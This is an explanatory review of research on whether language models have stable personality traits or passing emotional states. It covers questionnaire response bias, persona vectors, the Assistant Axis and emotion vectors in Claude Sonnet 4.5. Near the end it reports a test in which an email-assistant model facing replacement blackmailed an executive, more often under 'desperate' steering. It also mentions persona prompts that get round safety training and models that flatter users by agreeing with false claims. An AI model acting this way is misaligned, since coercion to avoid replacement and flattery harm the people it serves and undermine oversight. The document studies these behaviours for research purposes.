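The result held up under several checks. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to every item did not make any of the correlations negative. The bias was only slightly smaller in larger open models, and no size effect was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average, though still more biased than the average person, and ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

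The team also examined 24 measures of risk-taking, including tasks in which respondents choose between gambles. A tendency to pick whichever gamble is labeled "B" can bias a model's results on these tasks too. Across all 29 measures, the models' answers seemed highly consistent when all the items were keyed in the same direction, but this consistency fell to near zero on measures that balanced ordinary and reverse-keyed items. The correlation between a measure's share of reverse-keyed items and the models' apparent consistency was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Psychologists normally treat consistency among items as a sign that they measure a single trait, but in these models it mostly reflected the direction in which the items were keyed.

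The bias was fairly stable within each model, especially within a single questionnaire. A tendency to pick high numbers is therefore a lasting disposition, but not the one the questionnaires were meant to measure. In a latent state-trait analysis of one-sided items, it would add to the lasting component, so a model could have a large lasting share on a neuroticism scale without being neurotic.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not show that individual models lack traits. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally calm, the models would not differ in that trait, and bias would account for 100% of the differences in their answers, however stable the calm was. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or need a different kind of test.

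Response bias is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's anxiety scores. Ten items on the STAI state form indicate anxiety and ten indicate its absence, and the second ten are reverse-scored, so a model that gave every item the same rating would always score 50. GPT-4 scored 31 without a traumatic story and 68 with one. The experiment is therefore less open to this objection than many personality studies, though it measured only a reaction to context.

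### How much models differ from each other

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories made sense for a language model. The original items did not reach an acceptable standard, but some adapted versions did. The researchers then gave the best of the adapted inventories to 244 models from 49 families, where a family is a group of related models from one developer.

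Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions correlated so strongly (0.92 or more) that they amounted to a single dimension. In people these dimensions are largely separate, so someone can be both sociable and disorganised. Comparisons with base models, which have not been through post-training, suggested that post-training shifts scores towards socially desirable answers. A single tendency to give such answers could explain much of the correlation, since people generally approve of being agreeable, conscientious and calm.

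The 3% is compatible with the 81–90% for response bias because the percentages are shares of different totals. Differences between models make up 3% of all the variance in scores, while bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models. Models could therefore differ little, and mostly because of bias. With so little of the variance lying between models, Big Five scores are of little use for telling one model's character from another's. The remaining 97% need not come from passing states, since scores can vary for many other reasons.

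A few months earlier, the same group had made a broader critique in *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed earlier research to check models against six features that psychologists commonly attribute to personality traits, and concluded that models fully meet none of them.

| Feature of a trait | Evidence that models have it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from internal factors | Answers often fit together across items and tests | Answers change with the test format |
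| Stable over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | Another study found limited stability |
| Consistent across situations | Very little, though a fixed design could produce a core pattern | Scores shift with prompts, assigned personalities and conversation partners |
| Differs between individuals | Some studies found different profiles | Most models lean towards socially desirable answers |
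| Influences behaviour | Assigned personalities can change posts, essays and risk-taking | Self-reports do not consistently predict honesty or flattery |
| Sums up behaviour usefully | Human trait words are at least familiar | Items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply |

The features in the second and third rows matter most for telling traits from states, and both need some adjustment for models. A model's weights don't change just because time passes. If its scores change between January and June, the developer may have updated it, the software may have sampled different tokens, or the prompt may have changed. None of these resembles a person's character gradually changing with age, so a retest on an unchanged model mainly measures randomness in its answers.

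Even in people, a trait probably doesn't require giving the same answers in every situation. An irritable man, for example, gets angry mainly when provoked. A model whose anxiety score rises after a disturbing story could likewise have a stable tendency to react to such stories. But such a tendency would not explain why the score would change when someone relabels the answer options or reverses their order. This sensitivity is a much stronger objection to calling the score a trait, and the review cites many studies in which small changes to the prompt had large effects.

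Assigned personalities are a separate problem. If a researcher tells a model to be extraverted and its extraversion score rises, the result shows that the model can follow the instruction. It is evidence against a lasting trait in the weights only if the researcher expected that trait to withstand direct instructions. Human traits don't meet that standard either, since actors can play characters unlike themselves.

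### Evidence for stable profiles

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They tested 18 models and found that some models' personality scores were reliable and valid under specific prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. Prompts could also shift a model's scores in a chosen direction, and the text it wrote changed to match.

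They obtained 1,250 sets of answers per model by varying short biographical descriptions and the instructions around the items. The biographies gave the model different people to play, so much of the variation they analysed was between characters within one model. If a biography suggests an outgoing person, for example, a model that plays the part coherently will give answers about parties, strangers and public speaking that fit together. Reliable scores in this design show that a model can do this, but not that its weights contain an outgoing or shy disposition that remains without the biography.

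Questions about realistic situations may measure a model's own tendencies better than statements like "I like to go to parties". Researchers have expanded two short personality tests into 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They report that models give distinct and consistent answers, which depend strongly on the training data. Covering so many situations reduces the risk that one odd phrase determines the score, and it better fits Ryle's point that a trait shows itself in many ways. However, choosing the best of several responses differs from producing one in a live conversation.

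*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models show stable patterns of answers when questionnaires are repeated, and that these patterns distinguish one model from another. The patterns vary with the language and the answer format, and a model is harder to identify from its answers in a different language. This is good evidence that something in each deployed model lasts between tests, but weaker evidence that the lasting thing is agreeableness or neuroticism, because a stable response bias could be part of what identifies a model.

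*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that models' personality scores were more stable than their scores on symptom-related dimensions. One would expect this pattern in people, because symptoms of depression come and go while personality changes slowly. The models might have reproduced it from human text without having symptoms or a personality. According to the paper, its profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and stable answers need not indicate stable internal states.

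Models may also recognise the tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined whether models had memorised the items of widely used inventories, could score them, and could choose answers to get a particular score. Most of the models tested showed signs of such contamination. A model that has learned how a Big Five test is scored could give the same flattering profile every time, which would make its scores stable even if it had no lasting traits. Ben-Zion's team had guarded against a similar problem by rewording the STAI items, but personality researchers have often used the original wording.

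### What models report and what they do

A questionnaire score is better evidence of a trait if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-reported traits, such as agreeableness and self-regulation, with their behaviour, and found that the self-reports did not reliably predict it. For example, a model may rate itself as honest and still go along with a user's false claim.

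*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues against the possibility that unreliable answers cause this gap. When researchers gave models personas to play, the models' answers to a 44-item Big Five test were about as consistent as people's. Average values of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency among items, were between 0.79 and 0.86. Yet the scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07, so they accounted for at most about half a percent of the variation in behaviour.

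The paper attributes the failure to a mismatch between the traits and the tasks. The Big Five are very broad, and a broad trait often predicts a single act poorly in people too. Someone's agreeableness is a weak guide to whether he will correct a colleague's arithmetic. A narrower question about how he responds to colleagues' mistakes would probably predict this better. If this explanation is right, the low correlations are evidence against the Big Five as predictors of these tasks, but a model could still have narrower dispositions that the test does not cover.

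Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tried to remove the mismatch by building a questionnaire around things that models do. Contreras gave 25 models 240 direct statements and 60 scenarios covering 12 candidate dimensions of behaviour. The models' answers still did not predict their behaviour, which makes it harder to blame the gap only on questions designed for humans. A model's description of how it would respond to an insult is generated text, and the weights can make a patient answer likely on the questionnaire but a curt one likely when a user is rude.

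## Persona vectors: directions extracted for character traits

Models' answers to questionnaires don't predict their behaviour well, so some researchers look for traits in the activations instead. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that separates replies showing a character trait from replies that don't. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues introduced the method in a paper that Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. They worked with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, some of which are closer to temperament. Other groups have since extracted vectors for hundreds of traits.

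### From a description to a direction

The method needs only the name of a trait and a short description of it. For impoliteness, it works like this:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposed instructions. In a sample pair from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, one instruction is to be "impolite or harsh" and the other is to "remain polite and respectful". The language model also writes questions that might bring out the trait without naming it, and a guide for scoring the replies.
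2. The model under study answers the questions with each instruction as its system prompt. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow Chen's protocol and combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which makes 100 combinations.
3. Another model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply shows the trait. The researchers discard replies that did not turn out as instructed, such as a courteous answer to an instruction to be rude.
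4. For each remaining reply, they record the activations at a given layer and average them over all the tokens of the reply.
5. They average these values over the impolite replies and over the polite ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector for that layer.
6. They repeat this at several layers and usually keep a layer where adding the vector changes the replies most.

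In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) keep a pair of replies only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50, so the positive and negative sets still answer the same questions. The best layer depends on the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) most often found it at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

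Averaging activations over a reply discards how they vary from token to token. Suppose one five-token reply has activations of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 along some direction, and another has 20, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The first might come from a steady manner and the second from a single insult, but both average 4, so they contribute equally to the persona vector along that direction.

### What happens when researchers add the vector

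When Chen's team added the evil vector to the activations, the models began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter users, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. Anthropic concludes that the vectors causally affect the character a model expresses.

Sun and Zhang later extracted an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5-7B using 50 moral dilemmas, then measured how it affected the model's choices in economic games. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when Sun and Zhang added three times the vector. Subtracting the vector had weaker effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector raised offers in two of the games. Generosity and selfishness may therefore not be opposite ends of one direction, and researchers should not assume that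 a reversed anger vector represents calm.

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to 53 traits, several of which are close to emotions. The list includes "angry", "somber", "apathetic", "optimistic", "patient" and neuroticism. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. The 19 general traits include all of those listed above except patience. Of these 19, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b. The average gain across all 19 was about 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. Patience was natural in both models.

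Some of these gains may not be specific to the trait, because a strong push in any direction can disturb a model's replies. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran random and shuffled controls when they steered with vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They also extracted vectors at successive stages of pretraining and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of it. Vectors from early stages still steered the finished chat model, so the directions are durable. This does not show that the traits are durable, because a model's position along a direction can change from one reply to the next.

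When the system prompt asked gpt-oss-20b for evil replies, the model refused, so Zeng and colleagues had no positive examples to average. They instead extracted the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to 62 at the most effective layer. The original model's later layers could evidently still turn such activations into evil text, although its training prevented an ordinary prompt from producing them, much as foam packing keeps brittle glass from breaking. Some replies still ended in refusal, after the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content.

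### Predicting a reply before it starts

If a persona vector tracks something that shapes a reply, activations should be high along it before the reply begins. Chen's team tested this by combining various user questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Anthropic reports that activation along the evil vector tended to be high just before the model gave an evil response, and that the other two vectors behaved in the same way. Because the model had not yet written anything, this activation could not reflect evil words in its own output, though it could still reflect the system prompt's request for them.

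*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a related test using prompts written to express a trait at five levels. Scores along the persona vectors rose roughly with the level, but the relationship was weak for hallucination. The scores can therefore reflect how much of a trait a prompt requests, not just whether it requests the trait.

Predicting which prompt a model has received is easier than predicting which of its replies will show the trait. Suppose a researcher tries two questions with each of two system prompts:

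| System prompt | Activation along the evil vector before the reply | Evil score of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages evil | 1 | 10 |
| Discourages evil | 2 | 0 |
| Encourages evil | 8 | 90 |
| Encourages evil | 9 | 80 |

Across the four invented replies, activation and evil score have a correlation of 0.96, but within each prompt, the reply with the higher activation is the less evil one. A deployed model's system prompt often stays the same, so someone monitoring the model would need a positive correlation within prompts, which a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee.

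### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues extended the approach from single traits to whole characters in three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under five system prompts per role. They used a judge model to remove replies in which the model did not play the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role.

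They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles. The main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as this average activation minus the average for all the roles that the model fully played.

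Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it, but under steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get round safety training. Lu and colleagues also tried capping, which raises activations to a threshold on the axis if they fall below it and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The best settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

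The same group extracted vectors for 240 traits with Chen's contrasting instructions. They found that a few directions again covered most of the variation. These are some of the traits at the two ends of the main one:

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | methodical, calm, conscientious | edgy, whimsical, mercurial |
| Qwen 3 32B | calm, solemn, serious | mercurial, temperamental, manic |
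| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, earnest | impulsive, petty, bitter |

The list of traits mixes temperament with passing emotion. "Conscientious" names a trait, but "calm", "solemn" and "bitter" can describe either someone's character or a passing mood, and "manic" often describes an episode. "Temperamental" and "mercurial" describe how readily someone's moods change. A single mood can't show this, yet the judge scored every trait one reply at a time. A model told to be temperamental would have to fit several moods into one answer or would just sound irritable. Lu and colleagues describe the direction in Gemma and Qwen as running from regulated to reactive, which sounds like a difference in temperament, but the replies used to derive it could equally have differed in how agitated the model sounded at the time.

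To test whether models stay near the Assistant end, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to it when discussing coding and writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in a model's position on the axis during its next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before.

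That would make the model's position a brief state, and one conversation fits that description well. When Qwen was told to play a broker of inside information, it moved far from the Assistant end and gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it had moved back, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. But the statistics do not directly test whether earlier messages have a lingering effect. A distressed user tends to send one distressed message after another, so the model could stay far from the Assistant end either way. Sending the same message after different conversations would separate these possibilities.

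As with GPT-4's reaction to the traumatic stories, a model's readiness to move after an emotional disclosure would itself be a lasting tendency.

### Lasting tendency or present tone

Researchers usually describe persona vectors in terms of traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues treat a persona as a "behavioral disposition", though they admit that the term has no precise definition. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the vectors as directions that organise "dispositional profiles", from which a model can select a persona to suit the context. In *Persona vectors*, Chen's team suspects that personas are hidden factors that persist for many tokens, so a model that has just expressed one will probably express it again soon. They offer this to explain why vectors taken from past replies affect later replies, but say the mechanism is unclear.

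The extraction method suggests that the vectors capture present tone. The instruction to be impolite or harsh applies to every reply, whether or not the user has provoked it. The prompts in *Steering at the Source* (2026) likewise tell the model to "always try to be humorous" or to add a comic tone to its answers, whereas a humorous person can give a stranger directions without making a joke.

The filter also makes the trait vector more like a vector for a passing emotional state. Suppose a model plays an irritable character faithfully, answering ten calm questions politely and ten insults angrily. The judge finds no irritability in the polite replies, so the researchers discard them and include only the angry ones in the average. But an irritable person would also reply politely when nobody had provoked him. An instruction to be angry right now could have produced much the same ten angry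 replies, and therefore much the same vector.

Scores for a trait can also be high when the question doesn't test it. One question Zeng and colleagues used for patience comes from a pupil who asks whether 30 is bigger than 13. Almost any helpful answer sounds patient. The model's answer the fifth time the pupil asks would be a better test, but they scored single exchanges.

Forgiveness is a good test of whether a persona vector encodes a conditional tendency, because it requires an earlier wrong. Sun and Zhang extracted a forgiveness vector and had the steered model decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it before. As the steering grew stronger, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. It wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence while recommending a cautious sum of around $30. The vector therefore changed the model's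 tone more reliably than its tendency to forgive. The altruism vector did change what the model gave away, so persona vectors can affect more than style. But altruism needs no provocation, so this result doesn't show that the vector encodes a conditional tendency.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, offer a different kind of evidence for the trait reading. They extracted directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 385 scales with opposite ends, such as joyful and miserable. The system prompts named a fictional character known for the relevant quality, and the questions described situations in which people at the two ends would act differently. The researchers then compared how the directions relate to one another with how the scales relate in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. For example, if people who rate a character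 as cunning also tend to rate him as cold, the directions for cunning and cold should be similar. The two sets of relations correlated at 0.77.

People who rate a character from a novel or television series presumably judge him over the whole story, so their ratings reflect lasting qualities. The match with these ratings is weaker evidence that the model's directions also represent lasting qualities. Joy is the opposite of misery both as a temperament and as a feeling, and warmth goes with kindness over a lifetime or in one conversation, so directions for passing states could have a very similar structure. To distinguish the two, Geng and colleagues would need to extract a second set of directions, using the same words to describe momentary states, and see which set matches the human ratings better.

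Chen's team also uses the vectors to monitor "fluctuations in the Assistant's personality" during a conversation, and Anthropic loosely compares the vectors to parts of the brain that light up with different moods or attitudes. Both descriptions fit poorly with reading the vectors as traits, because a trait in the ordinary sense does not fluctuate this quickly.

Both uses make sense if the vector measures how the model is behaving at the moment and the trait is a pattern in those measurements. A model's average position on the impoliteness vector over thousands of conversations could indicate a lasting trait, and so could how far its position rises after an insult. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's usual position, and Chen's team uses the vectors to track such changes. On this view, the name "persona vector" is slightly misleading, because a single reading can't reveal a persona. The evidence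 seems to favour this view, mainly because of how the filter works.

### Experiments that could decide

The most direct experiment would use the replies that the filter now removes. A researcher could have a model play irritable and even-tempered characters, ask both only calm questions, and keep pairs of replies that the judge rates as equally polite. A direction that separated the irritable characters' replies from the even-tempered characters' replies could not come from a hostile tone. If activations along it also predicted which character would lose his temper at a later insult, the direction would be a good candidate for representing the disposition. If no direction separated the replies, or if it predicted nothing, the model might work out the character's anger only when the insult arrived.

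The researcher could describe the characters through stories about their past behaviour, and use new stories for the test, so that the word "irritable" can't explain the result. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) takes a similar precaution by contrasting high and low levels of a trait within the same situation and then rewording the texts. The selected features still captured the trait's meaning after the rewording. But some of them were active on trait-related words and others at the ends of clauses, so they may represent only what a passage describes and not any tendency in the model reading it.

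Researchers could also compare the model's replies to calm and provoking messages while steering with the ordinary irritability vector. If hostility rose only after provocation, the vector would be acting like a trait, even though it was extracted from openly irritable replies. They would need to test several steering strengths, because strong steering could make the model rude even without provocation and hide a difference that was visible at lower strengths.

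## Emotion vectors: directions extracted from characters who feel something

Persona vectors seem to measure a model's current manner better than its lasting character. Researchers design emotion vectors to capture passing states, extracting them from stories about people who feel a particular emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 171 of these vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published the results in April 2026. The wording of the story prompt largely rules out using the vectors to compare traits and states directly, even though several of the 171 words often describe a person's character.

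### From stories to vectors

For each emotion word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice, for about 205,000 stories in all. It was told to write about "a character who is feeling" the emotion without using the word itself or its direct synonyms. The stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings. In one anger story, a man learns that the neighbour who talked him into splitting the cost of clearing snow is worth $8 million. His computer mouse creaks in his grip, his face feels hot, and he leaves work early.

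The researchers then turned the stories into vectors:

1. They ran each story through Sonnet 4.5 and recorded the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged these activations over the tokens of each story, and then over all the stories for a word.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, taking enough of these directions to cover half of that variation.

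Suppose again that a model has only two activation numbers, and that they average (6, 5) for angry stories, (5, 1) for frightened ones and (1, 3) for happy ones. The average of all three is (4, 3), so the anger vector is (6, 5) − (4, 3) = (2, 2). If activations in neutral dialogues vary only in the first number, perhaps because it reflects how formal the text is, the fourth step sets that number to zero, leaving (0, 2). The researchers report that their main findings also hold without this step, though the readings then fluctuate more from token to token.

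An emotion vector for anger captures what distinguishes angry stories from stories about fear, pride, boredom and all the other emotions. Anything common to all the stories cancels out. Unlike a persona vector for impoliteness, the anger vector has no single opposite.

The team ran the vectors over large collections of other documents and found that each was most active on passages illustrating its emotion. They also varied the dose in a message from a user who reports taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, activation just before the reply increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" vector. Only the number changed between messages, so words that tend to accompany fear are unlikely to explain the result.

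### Temperament words on a list of feelings

Most of the 171 words, such as "angry", "joyful" and "terrified", name states. But the list also contains "cheerful", "grumpy", "kind", "lazy", "patient" and "stubborn", which English speakers often use to describe someone's character. It also includes "sleepy" and "worn out", which name bodily conditions rather than emotions. The list has "irritated" but lacks "irritable", which would have suited a comparison of traits and states much better.

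The prompt used the same frame for every word, so Sonnet 4.5 also wrote about characters who were "feeling" kind, lazy or stubborn. "Feeling kind" is odd English, and the obvious way to make sense of it is to show an episode of kindness. Similarly, a story about a character who is feeling stubborn might show her refusing to let a neighbour cut down a tree, but not whether she gives way easily on other days. The "stubborn" vector therefore probably represents stubborn behaviour in a scene more than a stubborn temperament.

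Some of the stories describe lasting patterns despite the frame. In one story for "loving", a man sets his alarm half an hour early each morning to meet a neighbour's dog. In another, a father travels to all of his daughter's puzzle competitions. A reader could reasonably conclude from these habits that both men are affectionate people. However, the prompt did not require such habits, and the average over 1,200 stories mixes them with single moments of tenderness.

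Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means clustering, a method that puts each vector in the group whose average is closest to it. Claude then named the groups. The words that often describe character did not form their own group.

| Word often used for character | Group | Some other words in the group |
|---|---|---|
| cheerful | Exuberant Joy | joyful, excited, thrilled |
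| grumpy, stubborn | Hostile Anger | angry, furious, irritated |
| kind | Compassionate Gratitude | loving, grateful, relieved |
| patient | Peaceful Contentment | calm, relaxed, serene |
| lazy | Depleted Disengagement | tired, bored, sleepy |

The prompt asked for a character who was feeling cheerful, and such a character behaves much like one who is feeling joyful. The stories would probably have produced these groups even if Sonnet 4.5 distinguishes a cheerful person from a joyful one, so the groups are weak evidence that the model treats cheerfulness as a kind of joy or grumpiness as a kind of anger.

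### What a map of valence and arousal leaves out

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and their arousal (how intense or activated they are). Fear, for example, is unpleasant and high in arousal, while contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors to see whether these dimensions also organise Sonnet 4.5's representations.

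The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The researchers were not especially surprised by this and expect that a much simpler model of word meanings might reveal a similar structure.

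This map does not show whether the model distinguishes traits from states, because both have a valence and many have a typical level of arousal. Being an irritable person and being irritated are both unpleasant, for example. Suppose a model represented each descriptor with three numbers, for pleasantness, intensity and whether the condition is lasting (+1) or passing (−1). "Irritable person" might be (−4, 2, 1) and "irritated" (−4, 2, −1). If the model had eight descriptors covering every combination of ±4, ±2 and ±1, the three numbers would have variances of 16, 4 and 1. The first two principal components would then cover 20/21 of the variance, or 95%, and a map of them would put "irritable person" and "irritated" on the same spot, even though their third numbers differ. A model without the third number would produce the same map.

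In Sonnet 4.5, the first two components leave 59% of the variance unexplained. A trait-state distinction could account for some of the remainder, although most of it presumably reflects other differences, such as the one between guilt and grief.

A gap between trait words and state words on the map would be just as hard to interpret. "Grumpy" might lie below "furious" only because grumpiness is milder. A researcher would have to compare an equally pleasant and intense trait and state before attributing the gap to how long each lasts.

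Subtracting the average could also remove the distinction between passing and lasting conditions from the emotion vectors, even if Sonnet 4.5 has it. Every story prompt asked for a present feeling, so if the model has a pattern that marks a condition as passing, that pattern should appear in the averages for all 171 words. In the three-number example, an experimenter who used only passing states would find −1 in the third place for every word. The overall average would also have −1 there, so subtracting it would leave 0. Traces of the distinction could remain if the stories for some words happened to describe habits more often.

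### Changing what the model prefers

A direction can match human ratings without affecting anything the model does. To find out whether emotion vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They asked Sonnet 4.5 which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, with each pair presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They compared the model's scores for answering "A" and "B" and used the results to give each activity an Elo rating, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important was rated 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping defraud elderly people 583.

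Next, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector activated on the words describing the activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher Elo scores, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

These correlations could arise because the vectors and the choices both depend on how pleasant an activity sounds. The researchers therefore added an emotion vector to the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If these scores work like chess ratings, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after a 212-point rise and about 15%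 of the time after a 303-point fall.

The team repeated this with 35 vectors in total. Vectors that correlated more strongly with the model's preferences also shifted those preferences more when used for steering (correlation 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, and it suggests that the correlations found without steering reflect something the model uses.

It is less clear how the vectors raise Elo scores. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half as large as a typical activation at that layer (a strength of 0.5), which is a strong push. When the researchers asked the model to describe the fraud while adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, it called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the rise in Elo scores may therefore come from the model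 losing track of the activity rather than finding it more appealing.

Steering had large effects on behaviour in a different test even at a tenth of the strength, though here the researchers applied it throughout the test and not just to a few words. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that it is due to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with the "desperate" vector added at a strength of 0.05, and in none with the "calm" vector at the same strength.

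The preference experiment also shows how a trait and a state might interact in a model. The ranking of 64 activities looks like a set of dispositions, because it summarises what the model would choose across thousands of separate prompts. Adding a vector was a temporary change, applied to a few words in one prompt, but it could still alter a choice, much as a gloomy mood can lead someone who usually enjoys parties to turn down an invitation. Without steering, a lasting preference for an activity may partly be a tendency for its description to activate pleasant emotion vectors. If so, the disposition would be in the weights and would affect particular choices partly through those vectors.

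### The same directions for every speaker

Participants in a conversation often feel different things. The Assistant may be calm while the user is furious. To learn how Sonnet 4.5 tracks these differences, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI, with a randomly assigned emotion for each participant. They then extracted separate vectors for each participant's emotion and for each participant's turns.

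| | While the Assistant speaks | While the human speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Human's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The present-speaker vectors for an emotion such as anger were very similar whether the speaker was the Assistant or the human. The two kinds of other-speaker vector were also very similar to each other. But present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to 0), so a probe built to detect the speaker's anger would register little when only the listener was angry. The vectors from the original stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors.

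Sonnet 4.5 seems to have two sets of emotion vectors, one for whoever is speaking and one for the other participant. The two sets were arranged in much the same way, with fear close to anxiety in both. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors.

This counts against the idea that Sonnet 4.5 has a separate representation of the Assistant's temperament. If it did, the direction for the Assistant's anger would probably differ from the direction for a human's anger. But the model apparently uses the same directions for any speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it largely inherits them from pretraining, before it learns to play the Assistant.

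The evidence is weaker for temperament than for emotion, however, because of how the researchers assigned the emotions. Suppose the Assistant's activations always contained an extra 2 along a direction representing patience, whether the dialogue made it angry, proud or sad. The average for each emotion would contain that 2, and so would the average across emotions, so subtracting the overall average from each emotion's average would remove it. The method therefore discards any lasting temperament, because temperament stays the same while the emotions vary. The Assistant in these dialogues was also a character in generated text, with emotions chosen at random, and might differ from the Assistant that answers real users. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that they may have missed representations specific to the Assistant.

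The Assistant could also have a temperament without any directions of its own, if the weights tend to activate the shared directions in a characteristic way when it speaks. One test provides weak evidence for this. It used eight messages whose emotional tone differed from that of a suitable reply, including a complaint that the last answer was useless, a dismissal of chest pains and a remark about ancient honey. In all eight cases, activation along the "loving" vector rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Because the rise occurred whether the user was rude or friendly, it looks like a stable tendency, though eight messages are a small sample. Post-training also changed how strongly several of the shared vectors activate before the Assistant replies, which is consistent with the Assistant having a temperament of this kind.

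The other-speaker vectors contain something that resembles a disposition too. Adding the one for anger while the model answered "Hi, Claude" led it to apologise, as if the user were upset, and adding the one for fear led it to offer reassurance. The researchers also looked for the present-speaker vectors closest to each other-speaker vector:

| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest emotions of the present speaker | Cosine similarity |
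|---|---|---|
| angry | sorry, guilty, docile | 0.36, 0.34, 0.33 |
| afraid | valiant, paranoid, vigilant | 0.27, 0.25, 0.22 |
| nervous | impatient, grumpy, irritated | 0.33, 0.32, 0.30 |

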